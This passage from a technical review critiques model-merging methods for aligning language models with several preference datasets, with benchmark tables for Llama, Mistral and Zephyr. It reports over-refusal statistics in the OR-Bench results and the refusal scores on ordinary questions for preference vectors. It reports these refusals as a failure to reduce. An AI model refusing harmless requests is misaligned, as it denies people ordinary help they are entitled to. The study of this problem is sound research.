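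Most of the large gains on Llama come from fewer refusals of harmless prompts. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27 to 69, while the share of safe responses on Salad-Bench fell from 91.2% to 89.9%. With OR-Bench excluded, Breadcrumbs and plain averaging do better than RESM, and DELLA with TIES scores below the starting model. RESM's lead on Mistral is more convincing because it still has the highest gain (3.4%) without OR-Bench.

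Merging did not give the best result on every objective. On Llama, RESM's average for helpfulness was lower than the best mixture's. Yang and colleagues suggest that nearly every preference dataset also rewards helpfulness, so the five models may have learned conflicting behavior for helpfulness as well as for honesty and safety.

### RESM's two additions

RESM sets each model's merging weight separately for each layer. In each row of a model's parameter changes for that layer, it keeps only the absolute changes that are more than three standard deviations above the row's mean. The model's merging weight is its share of the total size of these outliers across all the models. If two models have outlier totals of 6 and 2, they get merging weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

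Yang and colleagues intend this to suppress noise from unreliable preference labels. They say in an appendix that models with larger outliers get less weight, but the formula gives them more, so it would also favour a model that noisy labels had changed a lot.

RESM also chooses how many directions to keep in each layer. If a layer has $d$ directions and a share $\Omega$ of its weight changes are small, the number it keeps is

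$$k = d\,(0.2 + 0.6\,\Omega)$$

rounded down. A layer in which every change is small would keep 80% of its directions, and one with no small changes would keep 20%.

This rule may adapt to each layer much less than intended. It treats changes below 0.1 as small, but the models were trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$. An Adam step moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so a change of 0.1 would need about 200,000 steps in the same direction, or 26 million pairs at the paper's batch size. Unless the code rescales the changes first, almost all of them count as small and every layer keeps about 80%. The benefit over TSVM could then come from keeping a different number of directions rather than from adapting that number to each layer.

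| Version | Llama-3-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TSVM | 13.0 | 2.45 |
| With RESM's choice of directions only | 13.6 | 2.89 |
| With RESM's outlier weights only | 13.7 | 3.12 |
| RESM | 15.0 | 3.36 |

Each addition improved both models, but by less than a point on its own. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell whether such small gains would recur.

### Merging after sequential training

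Yang and colleagues also applied merging to their three-stage setting, where new preference data arrives over time. RESM gained 14.56% on Llama and 2.83% on Mistral, compared with 12.21% and 0.35% for the final model from sequential DPO. On Llama, the sequential model had already reached 13.00% after the second stage, so part of RESM's lead comes from the sequential model's decline in the last stage. On Mistral, sequential training lowered honesty from 62.2 to 57.4, and RESM raised it back to 59.2.

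Simpler methods were less reliable. Plain averaging gained 9.70% on Llama, much less than the final sequential model. On Mistral, plain averaging was the only one of the twelve existing methods to beat the final sequential model, by 0.17 points.

The paper leaves unclear whether these merges combined the saved models from the three stages or three models trained separately from the same start. The difference matters because each saved model contains all the earlier changes. If the stages change the weights by $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the average of the three saved models is

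$$\theta_0 + s_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}s_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}s_3$$

This keeps the oldest objective at full strength and reduces the newest to a third. Averaging separately trained models would give each a third.

### A comparison on identical datasets

Simple averaging did better in an independent test. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models on separate datasets for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness, then averaged the models. They compared the result with DPO on the pooled data, where each dataset's share was either equal or set by its size.

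Two versions of adaptive mixing were also tested. Adaptive mixing first trains a separate model on each dataset to find the lowest loss achievable on it, then trains one model on all the data, with more weight on whichever dataset is furthest from its lowest loss. This is similar to MAXRIGHT. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Objectives | Pooled by size | Pooled equally | Averaged models | Adaptive mixing |
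|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 40.2–41.8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 49.4 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 53.5–53.8 |
| All three | 51.0 | 45.0 | 51.5 | 53.2–54.4 |

Averaging the separately trained models beat both ordinary data mixtures in two of the three settings. In the third, which combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the pair most likely to conflict, an equal data mixture did better than averaging. Adaptive mixing performed best in every setting, and a developer who has already trained separate models for merging has done half the training that adaptive mixing requires.

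### When one model dominates

Averaging the helpfulness and harmlessness models with equal weight preserved harmlessness much better than helpfulness, a difference not visible in the average score. The UltraFeedback model had raised the AlpacaEval score from 8.6 to 17.6, but the merged model scored 12.2, keeping about 40% of the gain. On Toxigen, a test of toxic output, the harmlessness model scored a perfect 100 and the merged model scored 99.96.

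Lou and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they merged a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model trained on their altered version of PKU-SafeRLHF. SPO beat the merged model on 79.0% of AlpacaEval prompts but only 41.2% of safety prompts. They think the harmlessness model dominated the merged model because harmless responses follow simpler patterns, such as refusals.

Unequal signal strength could plausibly cause this. For example, halving the average margins from Bhandari and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF runs would leave 7 for harmlessness but only 0.3 for helpfulness. The artificial refusals in Lou and colleagues' data probably made the imbalance worse.

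The harmless model's dominance can't explain the whole result. If it did, the merged model should have been about as helpful as the model trained only on harmlessness, which won 31.4% of the AlpacaEval comparisons with SPO at 7B and 33.7% at 13B. The merged model won 21.0%. Its two win rates, 21.0% and 58.8%, are very close to the 22.0% and 59.5% of plain sequential DPO at 7B. The ideal formula would predict this similarity if merging added the two rewards at full strength, but the paper states neither the merged model's size nor its coefficients.

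Lou and colleagues also merged two reward models with equal weights. The merged model's accuracy was near chance on both objectives, at 51.2% for helpfulness and 48.2% for harmlessness, compared with 67.1% and 71.0% for the specialised models. This is weaker evidence against merging than it appears, because when two datasets give the same pair opposite labels, any single scorer must get one of them wrong.

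Lou and colleagues' test on four HelpSteer2 attributes is stronger evidence that SPO outperforms merging. SPO beat a merge of four DPO models in 66.2% of comparisons for helpfulness, 67.7% for correctness, 73.5% for coherence and 53.3% for verbosity. Its win rates against plain sequential DPO were lower on all four attributes. Lou and colleagues attribute the merged model's weaker results to conflicting preferences in the shared data. Dilution could also be responsible, because an equal average would keep only a quarter of each model's change.

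In other cases, merging dilutes safety. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after merging Qwen3.5 models. At 4 billion parameters, plain averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25%, whereas Task Arithmetic reached 50% and TIES 68.5%. Both higher rates came from models trained three times longer than the baseline. Developers therefore cannot assume that a merged model will lean towards refusal.

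### Preference vectors

Merging also lets a developer change the balance between objectives without retraining. Preference vectors, the method that Liang and colleagues developed, are designed for this. For each objective, they run DPO once on the normal pairs and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Subtracting the weights of the reversed model from those of the normal one gives the preference vector $\phi$. The final model is

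$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}$$

The coefficients $\eta$ set the strength of each preference, and a negative value reverses it. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly in tests as the coefficients varied from −1 to +1. Results on a validation set peaked near 1, which became the default. Changing a coefficient takes seconds and needs no GPU.

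The baselines were two reinforcement-learning methods and two forms of DPO. Reward Soup averages two models trained with separate rewards, and Safe-RLHF maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm. BFPO adjusts the DPO loss according to whether each response is safe. DPO-safe-first uses the helpfulness label when both responses are safe and the harmlessness label otherwise. All the methods used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

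The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. It also rated each model's responses to 817 ordinary questions from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal).

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal of ordinary questions | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.19 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.21 | 19 |
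| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.07 | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.10 | 4 |

Preference vectors were the most helpful and came closest to the reinforcement-learning methods on harmlessness, with about half as many refusals. In a small human evaluation, they won 77.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness. Reward Soup had the highest win rate on harmlessness, at 58.6%. The refusal score was worse on other models, rising to 0.26 on Mistral-7B.

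None of the baselines used DPO on the datasets shuffled together or one after another, so the experiment doesn't show whether merging works better than either approach. DPO-safe-first gives each pair a single label, much like Lou and colleagues' DPO-Mix baseline.

The reversed models appear to help a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, two automatic scorers rated the full method 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness, versus 1.45 and 1.27 for a merge of the two normal models. But subtracting a reversed model also makes the change larger. The normal and reversed changes had cosine similarities of about −0.7, so if they were equally long, the full vector would be about 1.8 times as long as the normal change alone. A fair comparison would scale up the simpler merge, which needs half as many training runs, by the same factor.

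Liang and colleagues then added two preferences to a 3-billion-parameter model, one for psychologically supportive answers and one for honesty. With all four vectors, every score was higher than the starting model's. But compared with the model that had only the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors, the helpfulness score fell from 1.39 to 1.01 and the harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67. A measure of overlap between the vectors rose from 0.41 with two preferences to 2.33 with four.

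### Costs and limits

Basic merging needs one training run per dataset, but the total amount of training need not exceed that of a mixed run, and the separate runs can happen in parallel. If the datasets arrive one by one, the developer needs only the new dataset for each run. Preference vectors double the number of training runs because each objective also needs a model trained on reversed preferences.

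Tuning can add many training runs and evaluations to the basic procedure. Testing all eight of Yang and colleagues' combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate on each of the five groups would take 40 runs. The merging coefficients also have to be searched, and trying five values for each gives 25 merges with two objectives but 3,125 with five. Creating a merge takes little compute, but each one needs its own evaluation.

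No choice of coefficients can satisfy two datasets that label opposite responses to the same prompt as preferred. For the pair with reward gaps of +2 and −1, the ideal merged model ranks response A higher when $w_1$ is more than half of $w_2$, and response B higher when it is less. Merging lets the developer choose between the two responses after training. But each coefficient applies to the whole model, so raising one to fix one kind of answer also changes the others, and the developer has to test every objective again.
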